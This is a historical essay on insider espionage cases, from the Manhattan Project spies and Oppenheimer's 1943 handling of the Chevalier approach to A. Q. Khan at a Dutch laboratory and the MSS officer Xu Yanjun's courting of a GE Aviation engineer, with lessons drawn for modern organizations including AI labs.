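The network collapsed because Gold had collected material from both Fuchs and Greenglass. After Fuchs confessed in 1950, the FBI found Gold, who led it to Greenglass in June. Greenglass then named Rosenberg. If Soviet intelligence had given each source a separate courier, Fuchs's confession might not have exposed Greenglass. Gold did not lead the FBI to Hall.

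Greenglass testified against his sister, Ethel Rosenberg, and her husband, Julius, and the United States executed both of them in 1953. He later retracted some of his testimony about Ethel, saying he had given it to protect his wife. Historians generally rank Fuchs or Hall as the most important atomic spy, ahead of the Rosenbergs, so the punishments depended more on who had talked than on the damage done.

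### George Koval, a trained officer

George Koval had a far more suspicious past than either Hall or Greenglass, but he lied about it. He was born in Iowa in 1913, moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932, became a Soviet citizen and took a chemistry degree in Moscow. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, then trained him and sent him back to the United States in 1940 to collect information on chemical and biological weapons. Most of what follows comes from a review of Ann Hagedorn's biography *Sleeper Agent* in the CIA's journal (CIA, 2021).

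The Army drafted Koval in February 1943. He used his real name on his induction papers, but wrote that his parents were dead and invented jobs in Iowa and New York to cover his years abroad. Hagedorn found that nobody did more than a cursory check. A call to one of the supposed employers might have exposed him.

The Army noticed Koval's technical ability, trained him further and posted him to Oak Ridge in August 1944. He was a planted insider, but the GRU had probably not arranged the posting. The historian Robert Norris called it "just a lucky hit for the GRU" in a paper that Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* quotes.

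He had a top-secret clearance, and his job protecting workers from radiation took him all over Oak Ridge in an Army jeep. He met his Soviet contacts while on leave in New York. In June 1945 the Army moved him to Dayton, Ohio, where a secret plant produced polonium for the device that started the bomb's chain reaction. He could again move freely around the site, according to the Nuclear Museum.

The company that ran the Dayton plant offered Koval a civilian job when he left the Army in 1946. He turned it down, apparently because peacetime checks were becoming stricter and would have exposed his lies. He returned to Moscow in 1948, and the FBI did not uncover his past until 1954, while investigating someone else. The public heard of him in 2007, when President Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous award.

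Of these cases, Koval's best supports basic formal vetting. No check could have revealed Hall's intentions, but Koval had made false statements about where he had lived and worked, and he seems to have expected even a fairly ordinary investigation to find them.

### What compartmentalization limited

A fourth Soviet source at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, became publicly known only in 2019. He was an Army technician who worked at the laboratory from 1944 to 1946 and helped monitor the first atomic test. Klehr and Haynes found him through FBI files on two brothers who informed on the American Communist Party. In 1955 a Communist contact told one of the brothers that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". The remark was secondhand and the contact was not a scientist, so it is unclear what Seborer passed on.

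| | Work | What he could hand over | Identified by investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Junior physicist, Los Alamos | Details of implosion and other parts of the bomb's design | 1950 |
| Greenglass | Machinist, Los Alamos | Rough sketches of parts and experiments | 1950 |
| Koval | Radiation safety, Oak Ridge and Dayton | Plant layouts and methods of producing plutonium and polonium | 1954 |
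| Seborer | Technician, Los Alamos | Unclear | 1955 |

Hall and Greenglass worked at the same laboratory in the same months, but Hall could report on how the bomb worked, while Greenglass could mostly describe the pieces he saw. This difference is consistent with the rule that kept technicians out of the colloquium, but the rule probably does not explain all of it, since Hall was a gifted physicist and Greenglass would have understood less even with the same access.

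Groves's rules limited people to what their jobs required, which left a gap for Koval, whose job as a radiation officer required him to go nearly everywhere. Safety inspectors, maintenance staff and, in a modern organization, system administrators also need broad access. They may not look important on an organization chart, so it is easy to check them less carefully than the senior scientists.

Compartmentalization also works less well against an adversary with several sources. If those sources work in different compartments, the adversary can piece together at least part of what the rules separate. Hall's reports supplemented and confirmed Fuchs's, although neither man knew about the other, and Koval's helped the Soviets check what other spies had told them.

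Compartmentalization did little to reveal spying. The National Counterintelligence Center dates the discovery of the Los Alamos spies to late summer 1945, but the arrests came only in 1950, and Klehr and Haynes's account of how the FBI reached each man fits the later date. Restricting information can still help investigators trace a known leak, because fewer people could have been the source.

Loyalty checks in the late 1940s flagged Seborer, though not as a spy. In 1949 his commanding officer at a Navy laboratory recommended removing him as a security risk because of his Communist associations. A review board overturned the recommendation, and the Navy kept him until he resigned in 1951 and left for the Soviet bloc. The Army also investigated his brother Stuart, but dropped the case because the accusations were anonymous, he had denied them, and people who knew him vouched for him.

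### The approach that Oppenheimer refused

Early in 1943, Haakon Chevalier and his wife came to dinner at the Oppenheimers' home in Berkeley. Chevalier, a close friend, taught French literature at the University of California. While he and Oppenheimer were alone in the kitchen mixing drinks, Chevalier mentioned that George Eltenton, a chemical engineer they both knew, had a way of getting technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer said he would have no part in it, and they dropped the subject.

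Time's *The Atom*, a 1954 report, described Chevalier as a conscious agent of the Soviet consulate, but Oppenheimer always maintained that Chevalier had not understood the significance of what he was doing. Either way, the approach made sense for the Soviets, because a friend can raise such a question casually, and if the answer is no, both people can treat the conversation as inconsequential.

Oppenheimer told nobody in security for several months. In August 1943, after an Army officer mentioned concerns about espionage in Berkeley, Oppenheimer volunteered to the local security officer that Eltenton was worth watching. The next day he repeated this to Pash, who secretly recorded the conversation.

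According to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an account based on the hearing transcript, Oppenheimer then named Eltenton but refused to name the intermediary, Chevalier, because he believed Chevalier was innocent. He also said that the intermediary had approached three people on the project, two of them at Los Alamos, and that a man at the Soviet consulate had experience with microfilm. Both claims were false, as he later admitted.

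Oppenheimer's story made things worse for the people he was trying to protect. It turned a single refused approach in a kitchen into an organized attempt to recruit at least three scientists, and Pash now had to look for those scientists. The security chief at Los Alamos concluded from Oppenheimer's reluctance that Oppenheimer himself was playing "a key part" in Soviet espionage.

In September Colonel John Lansdale, Groves's security aide, tried again. Oppenheimer told him it would be "a low trick" to involve someone he was sure had done nothing. In the same interview he named several people as past or present Communists, including his wife and two of his former students. When Lansdale asked about Chevalier, Oppenheimer said only that he knew him well and that Chevalier was "quite a Red".

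Oppenheimer had told Groves that he would give the name if ordered to. Groves did not give that order until December, when Oppenheimer identified Chevalier. Oppenheimer remembered also telling Groves then that there had been only one approach, to himself. But the telegrams sent to security offices afterward still referred to three attempts, and by another account Oppenheimer told Groves that the person approached had been his brother Frank.

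In 1946, FBI agents questioned Chevalier for ten hours and, according to him, claimed to hold sworn statements from three scientists he had supposedly approached. That September, Oppenheimer told the FBI that he had invented the three approaches.

### The 1954 hearing

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the atomic program after the war, unanimously cleared Oppenheimer in 1947. The government already knew about the Chevalier affair by then. By 1953 he had made powerful enemies, partly by opposing a rapid program to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his clearance that December, and a three-member board heard the case over four weeks the following spring.

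The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, returned repeatedly to the interview with Pash. When Robb asked Oppenheimer why he had invented the three approaches, he answered, "Because I was an idiot." He added that he had been reluctant to mention Chevalier and, no doubt, himself.

The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and had shown "a high degree of discretion" with secrets, but it recommended by two votes to one against restoring his clearance. The majority wrote that "any doubts whatsoever must be resolved in favor of the national security" and was troubled that he had dined with Chevalier in Paris only months earlier.

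In June a majority of the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) agreed, finding "fundamental defects in his 'character'". It blamed Oppenheimer for waiting eight months to report the approach and for refusing to name Chevalier for almost four more. He had admitted that the refusal impeded an espionage investigation. The majority also pointed out that he must have lied either to Pash in 1943 or under oath in 1954. It said his opinions on the hydrogen bomb had played no part in the decision.

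Henry Smyth, the commissioner who disagreed with the majority, argued in *Dissenting Opinion of Henry De Wolf Smyth* (1954) that Oppenheimer's character and associations mattered only if they made him more likely to reveal secrets. Security officers had followed Oppenheimer, listened to his calls and read his mail for much of the previous 11 years without finding that he had revealed any. Smyth called the lies about Chevalier inexcusable, but they were old, Oppenheimer regretted them, and he had done nothing similar since.

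The two opinions differed mainly over what a clearance is for, rather than over the facts. The majority treated cooperation with security officers as part of a trusted person's duties, so persistent failure to cooperate was disqualifying in itself. Smyth treated the security system as a means of keeping secrets, and Oppenheimer had kept them. Groves took a third view. He testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer in 1954 because he read the law as requiring him to consider only whether Oppenheimer might be a danger, regardless of his usefulness. That usefulness had been the main reason for clearing him in 1943.

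In December 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision. She found that the commission had used a flawed process and broken its own rules, and she affirmed that Oppenheimer had been loyal. His conduct in 1943 is still a poor example of how to report an approach.

### Reporting a friend

Oppenheimer refused to name Chevalier because he trusted his friend's character. He may well have been right, but he could not know whether Chevalier or Eltenton had spoken to anyone else, and investigators could not find out without the name. Fuchs's colleagues had been just as confident about him. A person who reports an approach can say that the friend seemed innocent and let others check.

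Oppenheimer also had reason to fear what would happen to Chevalier. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the University of California dismissed Chevalier shortly after Oppenheimer named him. The center considers it unlikely that Chevalier ever passed on secrets. People will be more willing to name a friend if they trust the organization to look into the name and not treat it as proof of guilt.

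Physicists in 1943 had little experience of espionage. Isidor Rabi, a physicist and friend of Oppenheimer's, told the board that if someone had approached him then, he would have thrown the person out and probably done nothing more. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had opposed Oppenheimer over the hydrogen bomb, said that scientists "were all little children" in this respect and had suddenly had to learn that people who seemed all right might be spies.

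The hearing may have discouraged later reports. Nobody had accused Oppenheimer when he came forward, yet 11 years later the commission used both the delay and the report against him. He would have avoided most of the trouble by telling the truth promptly. But someone who has already waited several months could reasonably conclude from his case that silence is safer, even though a late report is still useful to investigators. An organization that wants late reports can forgive the delay and still insist on a truthful account.

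## A. Q. Khan at a Dutch engineering laboratory: a colleague's warning set aside, 1972–1975

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who joined a Dutch engineering laboratory in 1972 and later led the program that enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons. In 2004 he confessed to passing nuclear secrets to other countries, including Libya, Iran and North Korea. The Dutch authorities checked him before he started work and, unlike MI5 with Fuchs, found nothing against him, so any warning had to come from people who worked with him.

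### The subcontractor

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up Urenco in the early 1970s to enrich uranium for power stations. Its Dutch plant, at Almelo, used gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 moves toward the wall and leaves the gas near the center richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant connects many of them in cascades. The same technology can enrich uranium for reactors or, with more passes, for bombs.

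A centrifuge needs parts that can survive extreme speeds, so much of the secret knowledge concerned metals and how to shape them. FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory owned by the engineering group VMF-Stork, did some of the work in this area. It hired Khan, who had studied metallurgy at Delft, in May 1972 for research on the centrifuge project.

The Ministry of Economic Affairs, which was responsible for the project's security, rated the sensitivity of Khan's post as low. The domestic security service, the BVD, therefore ran only a simple search of records, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten* (1979), a report by the committee of the Dutch lower house that oversaw the intelligence services. The Dutch also consulted the Belgian service, because Khan had taken his doctorate at Leuven, but learned nothing.

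A fuller check might not have found more, since Khan, like Theodore Hall, may have had no plan to spy when he was hired. The rating was the weaker part of the arrangement because it was based on the assumption that a metallurgist would see only metallurgy. In 1979 the interior minister was still telling the committee that Khan's post had not exposed him to vital information. However, a secret government report from July of that year had concluded that Khan could have gathered everything FDO knew about centrifuges. The Dutch investigative radio program Argos obtained the report and quoted this finding in *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005).

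In the British House of Commons, one member objected that Khan "was never employed by Urenco" and that the company should not be blamed (Hansard, 1979). He was right that Urenco had not employed Khan, but FDO also held Urenco's secrets and chose its own staff. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, a website on the history of Dutch nuclear power, it emerged in 1987 that two Czech trainees might also have had access to FDO's centrifuge research from 1968 onward. An AI lab that gives contractors access to its models similarly depends on how those contractors choose their staff.

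### Translation work

In the autumn of 1974 Khan spent two weeks translating inside the Almelo plant. This went well beyond the work the BVD had cleared him for, and the committee recorded no new check before the visit. The minister told the committee that the visit had "since emerged", which suggests that the BVD had not known about it at the time.

Khan also translated at home. FDO needed English versions of its reports on how to make certain centrifuge parts and accepted Khan's offer of his wife's help. He took the reports home, although some were classified as confidential. FDO's head of personnel, who was also its security inspector, later listed the reports that "Mr or Mrs Khan" had translated.

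Khan's access seems to have widened without anyone at FDO deciding that it should. The laboratory had documents to translate, and he was willing and already on the staff. Finding a cleared translator would have taken time, and refusing his offer would have meant telling a helpful colleague that the rules applied to him.

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. By the usual account, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later that year to offer his expertise, and met him in December. If so, Khan volunteered, and did so within a few months of his visit to Almelo. India's test also gave reason to review who had access to enrichment technology. Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, then economic affairs minister, told the Tweede Kamer in 2006 that until the early 1970s nobody had seen centrifuges as a proliferation threat. Khan's post was rated at the end of that period.

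What Khan took is still disputed. Brinkhorst said it was "probably" knowledge of Urenco's suppliers and contacts with them, rather than blueprints. He thought Khan had mostly reconstructed the technology, because Khan wrote after leaving to ask for details he did not have. Frits Veerman, a colleague of Khan's, said Khan had kept drawings and reports at his house.

Argos found evidence that Khan had seen more than the government admitted. The secret report said only that he could have seen drawings of the 4M, the most advanced Dutch centrifuge of the time. But its attachments listed 4M work that FDO had assigned to him, including metals research, tests of welds in the pipes between machines and, from 1975, translating reports. The version the government gave parliament in 1980 did not mention the 4M. It stated that investigators had not proved that Khan deliberately took secrets or passed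 them on, but that Pakistan had plausibly obtained sensitive knowledge through him and saved considerable time.

Brinkhorst and Argos could both be right. Someone who had translated the reports and tested the welds could remember a great deal without having a blueprint, and would still have had gaps to fill. A list of suppliers is also easy to remember, and Pakistan could have used one to find out where to buy parts it could not yet make.

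### Frits Veerman

Veerman was FDO's technical photographer and a friend of Khan's. He later said that he took Khan everywhere until he realized something was wrong. The Dutch interior ministry's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a review of how the state had treated him, draws on the surviving files. In September 1976 Veerman told investigators that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. He had also received several offers of a free trip to Pakistan.

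These approaches resemble the recruitment cycle Burkett describes, although Khan was an engineer, not an intelligence officer. Khan became friends with Veerman, then offered him a favor and asked him to do something close to his ordinary job. Veerman was useful because he could photograph documents without attracting attention.

The ministry's review treats the following warnings as established.

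| When | What Veerman did | Who heard it |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Telephoned twice, anonymously, with suspicions about a foreign colleague | A director's secretary at the parent company |
| 1976 | Expressed surprise that a foreign colleague saw information about enrichment equipment | His supervisor, during a car journey |
| September 1976 | Described his suspicions of Khan in detail | The parent company's directors and a BVD officer |
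| June or July 1977 | Showed a letter in which Khan asked for photographs of secret items | FDO's management |

Veerman had undergone a security check before he could see this information, so Khan's access surprised him. But he kept his remark to the supervisor vague because he knew the supervisor and Khan were on good terms. In 2020 he told ministry officials that his managers had studied with Khan and that he had expected them to cover for one another. The record of that meeting is attached to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken's *Beslissing op klacht*, the minister's ruling on Veerman's complaint.

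Veerman was afraid and called anonymously, which made his early warnings easy to ignore. The ministry could not establish whether he named Khan in the calls, and nobody could call him back. If a director did receive the message, he would have known only that someone was unhappy about a foreigner. But Veerman had no better place to report his suspicions. He believed that the people entitled to hear them were Khan's friends, and the head of personnel, who was also responsible for security, had let Khan take classified reports home.

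Veerman's account changed over the years. In 1980 he told the police that he had informed his superiors about Khan's odd interest in centrifuges while Khan still worked at FDO. The government's 1979 investigation and the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority, the Huis voor Klokkenluiders, both date his first detailed report to September 1976, about nine months after Khan had left the country. The evidence therefore does not fully support the familiar story that FDO ignored a clear warning in time to stop Khan. Dirk van Delft, whose book *Splijtstof* is broadly sympathetic to Veerman, doubts that taking Veerman seriously would have stopped Khan, but thinks better intelligence work by the BVD might have.

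### Moved, not arrested

Officials had begun to suspect Khan without a detailed report from Veerman. By 1975 they knew that he had shown a special interest in parts of the centrifuge project, and a security official at the Ministry of Economic Affairs had him taken off centrifuge work. The BVD investigated him a second time but could not establish that he had obtained vital information. Around the end of the year Khan went to Pakistan on leave and did not return. He formally remained an FDO employee until March 1976.

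Piet Hein Donner, the justice minister, defended this decision in the 2006 debate. He said Dutch prosecutors needed concrete evidence of a crime and had only suspicions until 1979, when it became known that Pakistan was building an enrichment plant.

Ruud Lubbers, economic affairs minister in 1975 and later prime minister, suggested another explanation in 2005, that the CIA had wanted the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him. Donner replied that the transcript showed Lubbers speculating, and that intelligence services did not usually call on economic affairs ministers. The second point is weak because the economic affairs ministry ran the project's security and one of its officials had moved Khan. The interior minister, Johan Remkes, said that the Dutch service knew of no such American request. He confirmed that it had been in touch with foreign services about the affair but refused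 to say whether the CIA was among them. Krista van Velzen, a Socialist MP, said that former CIA employees contradicted the government.

The American request remains unproven, and the known facts can be explained without it. Responsibility for Khan was divided between Economic Affairs, which set the rating and decided on security measures, and the BVD, which answered only for the quality of its checks. Moving him cut off his access to new material and avoided confronting him on thin evidence. But it did not establish what he had already seen, and it may have alerted him that he was under suspicion.

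The Dutch were also slow to warn their partners. In January 1980 the British MP Tam Dalyell asked why they had taken four years to tell Britain about the breach. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, replied that the Dutch had examined how far officials understood the breach's significance, but that she could not discuss their confidential report (Hansard (1980)). Britain had similarly kept its own doubts about Fuchs from the Americans.

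Dutch prosecutors registered a case against Khan in 1981. On November 14, 1983, a court in Amsterdam convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret centrifuge data and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds, because the authorities had sent the summons to an address where he was not living and could not show that he had received it. In June 1986 prosecutors decided not to retry him because the events were old and Pakistan would not extradite him. The Netherlands had declared him an undesirable person but let him visit at least three times on humanitarian grounds, according to Kernenergie in Nederland.

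Most of the criminal file has disappeared, and only the hearing record and the verdict survive. In 2005, archive inspectors thought officials had probably destroyed the rest under the normal rules, but could not rule out that someone had borrowed it and never returned it.

### What reporting cost Veerman

Veerman's best evidence was the 1977 letter, which asked him outright to photograph state secrets. In 1979 he told the BVD that a director at FDO had asked him for the letter several times, said it would be dangerous for the company if the police got hold of it, and suggested burning it. Veerman kept it, and gave the BVD his letters from Khan that same year.

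FDO had its own reasons to want the letter gone. After Khan left, it had sent parts to Pakistan at his request. Prosecutors later investigated it for this, but a court acquitted it in 1984. In *WOB*, the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel lists government documents that include a summary of FDO's deals with Pakistan and a letter of recommendation FDO wrote for Khan.

In October 1977, three or four months after Veerman showed the letter to management, FDO applied for permission to dismiss him. It said technical change and a weak economy had left too little work. He lost his job on July 1, 1978, and went to work in the office of a social insurance agency. Secrecy rules kept him from telling his wife's family why he was out of work, and he said people around him began to distrust him.

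Two later inquiries appear to disagree about why FDO dismissed Veerman. In 1986 the National Ombudsman found no direct link between the dismissal and the information Veerman had given the BVD. In July 2020 the Whistleblowers Authority found it plausible that his reporting had led to a change in his duties and to his dismissal, as the interior minister told parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Raak* (2020). The authority's finding is the better guide to FDO's reasons because it examined the employer and heard witnesses whom the Ombudsman had not, while the Ombudsman was investigating a complaint against the BVD. The timing also supports the authority's finding.

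The evidence that the state also punished him is weaker. Veerman estimated that the BVD and the police had questioned him about 30 times, and said they had searched his home and told him to keep quiet. The interior ministry found records of three BVD interviews, in 1976 and 1979, and one police interview, in 1980, but no trace of a search. In the 1980 interview, Veerman put the number of BVD visits at three or four.

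Veerman said the worst episode took place at an Amsterdam prison in 1983. He described being in a locked room with ten or twelve men who told him he had brought his dismissal on himself by talking about Khan. *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), a Socialist Party article, says he was arrested and interrogated for three days, but the surviving summons called him as a witness on a single day, February 16. No record of the interview exists, and FDO's former lawyer, whom Veerman remembered sitting beside him, could not recall being there. Van Delft notes that Veerman's stories grew with retelling, and Veerman's son agreed that he could exaggerate. His memory is therefore poor evidence for the details, but without records the ministry could not show that the interview had been proper.

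Veerman died in February 2021. In early 2022 the minister rejected Veerman's complaint against the security service, but called his decision to report Khan highly praiseworthy and said he had deserved appreciation instead of dismissal. The Whistleblowers Authority has since named a lecture after him.

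## GE Aviation: an intelligence officer courts an engineer, 2013–2018

Xu Yanjun was an officer of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), which handles foreign intelligence, and his job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. In 2017 he started courting an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati. Khan had courted Veerman similarly, but Xu was a professional who approached people at several companies. The FBI later searched an Apple account where Xu had backed up his phone, so the trial record covers the recruiter's side as well as the engineer's.

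### Choosing whom to approach

Between 2013 and 2018 Xu and his colleagues invited numerous aviation experts to give talks in China. Judge Davis wrote in the appeals court's opinion, *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024), that Chinese aviation specialists met Xu before a visit to learn which technology he wanted. They also met the visitor, and afterward judged what the visit had yielded and what to ask for next. Xu was therefore working from a list of wanted technology, as in the spotting step of Burkett's cycle.

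In a four-hour conversation with Chinese engineers, which he recorded himself, Xu explained how he looked for potential recruits. According to The New York Times' *The Daring Ruse That Exposed China’s Campaign to Steal American Secrets* (2023), he said someone interested in aircraft would search for employees of Boeing or Lockheed, then find out what each one worked on.

Xu used Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, to help assess possible recruits. He gave Ji the names of at least nine in the United States, and Ji sent back background reports, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. In 2016 Ji joined the US Army and told the MSS that he had infiltrated the military, which made him a planted insider.

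Xu generally picked people with connections to China and adapted his approach to each. He told an IT specialist at Boeing that he had been in touch with the man's father, an academic in China. After the parents of an engineer at the aviation company Fokker lost their home to a development project, Xu helped them, and the engineer accepted an invitation to China. Arthur Gau, an engineer at Honeywell, received $5,000 and his airfare for a talk in Nanjing, and later pleaded guilty to exporting controlled information without a license.

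### The lecture in Nanjing

The GE engineer designed composite casings for jet-engine fan blades, a field in which GE led the world. In March 2017 he accepted a LinkedIn request from Chen Feng, an official at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. He often connected with strangers on the site and thought little of it. Days later, Chen invited him to give a talk.

The engineer told The New York Times that he had once wanted to be a professor and felt honored. He had grown up poor in a Chinese village, and the trip would let him see his family for free. GE's rules required him to ask permission, but the company was reluctant to approve even conference talks in the United States, so he expected a refusal and did not ask.

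When Chen asked for the latest developments in composite engine parts, the engineer replied that he could give only a general report and could not share GE's proprietary information. But before he left, he copied five GE training files to his personal laptop to help him write his slides. The files were export-controlled, so he needed a license to take them abroad.

In Nanjing, Chen introduced the engineer to Xu as "Qu Hui", an official of a provincial science association. Xu gave the engineer a box of tea and joined him for meals. After the talk on June 2, Chen handed the engineer an envelope containing $3,500 in cash for his travel and fee. The FBI agent Bradley Hull stated in *Criminal Complaint* (2018) that the engineer understood the money came from the association.

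All this was part of the developing step, and the audience's questions also tested the engineer. One student asked about the structure of a material in his slides, and he answered that it was proprietary. James Gaylord, a retired FBI agent who had interviewed many such visitors, told The New York Times that they often refuse to answer at first, then tire and start "answering around the edges".

GE's files may have leaked anyway. When the projector failed, the engineer let a university employee put a USB drive into the laptop that held all five files, according to WCPO's *How the Cincinnati FBI cracked the Chinese spy case at GE Aviation*. MSS officers also copied data from visitors' computers in their hotel rooms while Xu's colleagues took the visitors to dinner. GE later described the impact of the engineer's visit as "minimal".

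### How the trip came to light

The FBI, the prosecutors and GE have declined to explain how investigators learned of the trip. In *Tricked and Extradited* (2026), a SpyCast podcast interview with Hull, the host said that US officials had found the engineer carrying thousands of dollars on his way home. Hull did not address this. It is therefore unclear whether GE's own monitoring had detected the copied files.

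On November 1, 2017, GE collected the laptops of everyone in the engineer's group for what it called a security review. Security officers then asked him about China, and he said he had seen only friends and family. He repeated this to two FBI agents until they confronted him with evidence that he had visited the university. After an interview that Hull said lasted nearly eight hours, he agreed to cooperate. Prosecutors promised not to charge him, provided he never worked in aviation again. GE put him on unpaid leave and fired him some months later.

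Hull told SpyCast that when the FBI raises a concern about an employee, many companies fire the person and treat the matter as closed. The Dutch authorities did something similar with Khan when they moved him off centrifuge work without establishing what he had already seen. GE instead let the exchange continue, and its experts approved every document the engineer sent. This gave the FBI time to identify "Qu Hui" through his Apple account and to find other people he was courting.

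### What Xu asked for

On the FBI's instructions, the engineer offered to give another talk around Chinese New Year, when the university would be empty. Chen passed him on to Xu, as the FBI had hoped. Agents scripted replies for each way the conversation might go, and the engineer put them into his own words. The agents knew from Xu's diary that Xu disliked his boss, so the engineer complained about his own.

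The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2018) dates Xu's requests:

- **January 8, 2018:** Xu said he would ask researchers what technology they wanted and tell the engineer what to prepare.
- **January 23:** He asked for information on how GE specified and designed its engines. When the engineer warned that GE might block the email, Xu agreed that sending it from work "might be inappropriate".
- **February 4:** He sent questions about composite fan blades and casings. The engineer said that some of them involved commercial secrets, and Xu replied that they would discuss it in person.
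- **February 5:** He asked for a list of every file on the engineer's GE laptop, with instructions for making one.
- **February 28:** He asked the engineer to bring the laptop to a meeting in Europe.
- **March 10:** He told him to "download more data", adding that anything related to design would do.

GE had altered the documents and removed anything sensitive from the file list before the engineer sent them.

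These messages cover the last steps of the cycle, but Xu never asked the engineer outright to spy or told him whom Xu worked for. He came closest in February, when he remarked that, if they were going to do business, "this won't be the last time". James Olson, a former CIA counterintelligence chief, testified that the laptop request showed Xu moving into the "producing stage", when a recruit starts to deliver.

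By then, the FBI was encouraging Xu. In January it had the engineer write that he feared layoffs and was collecting as much information as possible. The messages are good evidence of what Xu wanted, but not of how quickly he would have pressed someone who was hesitating. In the five months between the talk and the FBI interview, Xu seems to have done little more than stay in touch and invite the engineer back.

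### Arrest, trial and release

Xu wanted to meet in Amsterdam. The FBI preferred Belgium because its law on economic espionage resembles the American one, which made extradition easier. Xu objected that he had no permission to go there. The engineer replied that his boss was giving the team an Easter lunch in Brussels, and Xu gave in. FBI staff from the US embassy held the lunch, posing as the GE team in case anyone was watching.

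Belgian police arrested Xu and a colleague near the chosen café on April 1, 2018. Xu had $7,000 in cash, blank memory cards and an empty hard drive, and investigators recovered photographs of the engineer and his family. Someone remotely wiped the colleague's phone before the FBI could read it.

A grand jury charged Xu with conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage, and with conspiring and attempting to steal trade secrets. None of the four counts required prosecutors to prove that he had obtained GE's secrets. His lawyers argued that the FBI had tricked him and that he had only wanted an academic exchange. A jury in Cincinnati convicted him on all counts on November 5, 2021. The appeals court later rebutted the defense's argument, pointing out that Xu would not have needed an alias, a cover story for his trip or a warning against using GE's email if he had wanted only public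 information.

Prosecutors asked for 25 years, according to Fortune (2022), and on November 16, 2022 the judge imposed 20. He estimated that Xu had intended to cause a loss of about $50 million, assuming that a Chinese rival would take 1% of GE's commercial engine business for one year. GE had told Hull that losing the contents of the laptop would have cost about $1.42 billion, counting the staff time and testing that went into them.

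Xu argued on appeal that the conspiracy counts combined separate schemes, that Olson had told the jury what Xu intended, and that the sentence was unreasonable. The court rejected all three arguments in August 2024. That November President Joe Biden cut the sentence short "in the national interest" (Justice Department's *Executive Grant of Clemency*, 2024). Xu had been in custody for less than seven years. Biden also granted clemency to Ji, as part of an exchange in which China freed three Americans, Mark Swidan, Kai Li and John Leung (Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*).

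The engineer drove for Uber Eats for a couple of weeks and eventually found an engineering job outside his specialty. He told The New York Times that he should have consulted his employer and his family before accepting the invitation.

### What colleagues and employers could have noticed

Academics do most of what the engineer did in 2017 all the time. The differences were small at first.

| Step in the cycle | Ordinary version | What was different here |
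|---|---|---|
| Spotting | A stranger in the same field sends a LinkedIn request | Nothing the engineer could see |
| Assessing | The host and the speaker agree on a topic | The host wanted the employer's technology, not the speaker's published research |
| Developing | The host pays for the trip, gives a small gift and invites the speaker back | GE did not know, and a second organization appeared and paid in cash |
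| Recruiting | Someone who heard the talk asks for more detail | The questions concerned internal designs, and Xu wanted to avoid work email |
| Handling | The two meet again when one of them is traveling | Xu wanted the company laptop, away from the engineer's coworkers |

His coworkers could have noticed very little. According to WCPO, they knew he was going to China but thought it was for a family wedding. But GE could in principle have spotted him copying export-controlled files to a personal computer on the day he left. It already had guarded gates, confidentiality agreements, regular training and limits on who could see what, but these did not stop him from copying the files.

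Only the engineer knew that it was unclear who was hosting him and that he had received an envelope of cash, so the best chance of an early warning was for him to tell someone. GE's strictness probably made that less likely. Employees who expect to be refused permission for a talk have a reason to hide it even if they are innocent, and once they have hidden the trip they cannot easily report what happened on it. A research group that approves most talks quickly, and asks who is hosting and paying, would hear about more of them.

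The Boeing specialist dealt with Xu on his own. He stopped replying when he realized that Xu was interested in "something else that I could not provide" rather than his expertise in project management. Breaking off contact protects the person approached, but colleagues learn of the danger only if that person also reports it.

Chinese ancestry or a trip to China would have been a poor warning sign. Lecture invitations and China's talent programs reach many researchers who never pass on secrets, and several US prosecutions of academics with ties to China failed.

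### Official warnings about job sites

On June 3, 2026, the FBI, Britain's MI5 and the security services of Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint bulletin about online recruitment by China's military intelligence services, which are separate from the MSS. The agencies called the joint notice unprecedented (Bloomberg Government, *US, ‘Five Eyes’ Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat*, 2026). New Zealand's service first warned the public about such recruitment in 2024 (NZSIS, *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*). China has repeatedly rejected such accusations as "pure fabrication" (Arab News, *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat*, 2026).

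The bulletin, which Canada published as *Safeguarding our secrets*, describes an approach in which the target makes contact first. Officers pose as consultants or recruiters based outside China and advertise for analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork. They rank résumés by how likely each applicant is to have sensitive access, so applicants do part of the spotting and assessing for them. Any interview is virtual. The applicant then writes a trial report on a broad subject such as international trade, much as the GE engineer began with a general lecture. The "client" then asks for more privileged information, and the conversation moves to an encrypted app. Applicants earn from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report.

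The agencies wrote mainly for government and military staff, but they also listed academics and think tank employees with indirect access to government information. Some people at AI safety groups fit that description and would not find a paid request for a short report strange. The agencies say they have identified people who did such work, and that some faced prosecution or lost their jobs or clearances.

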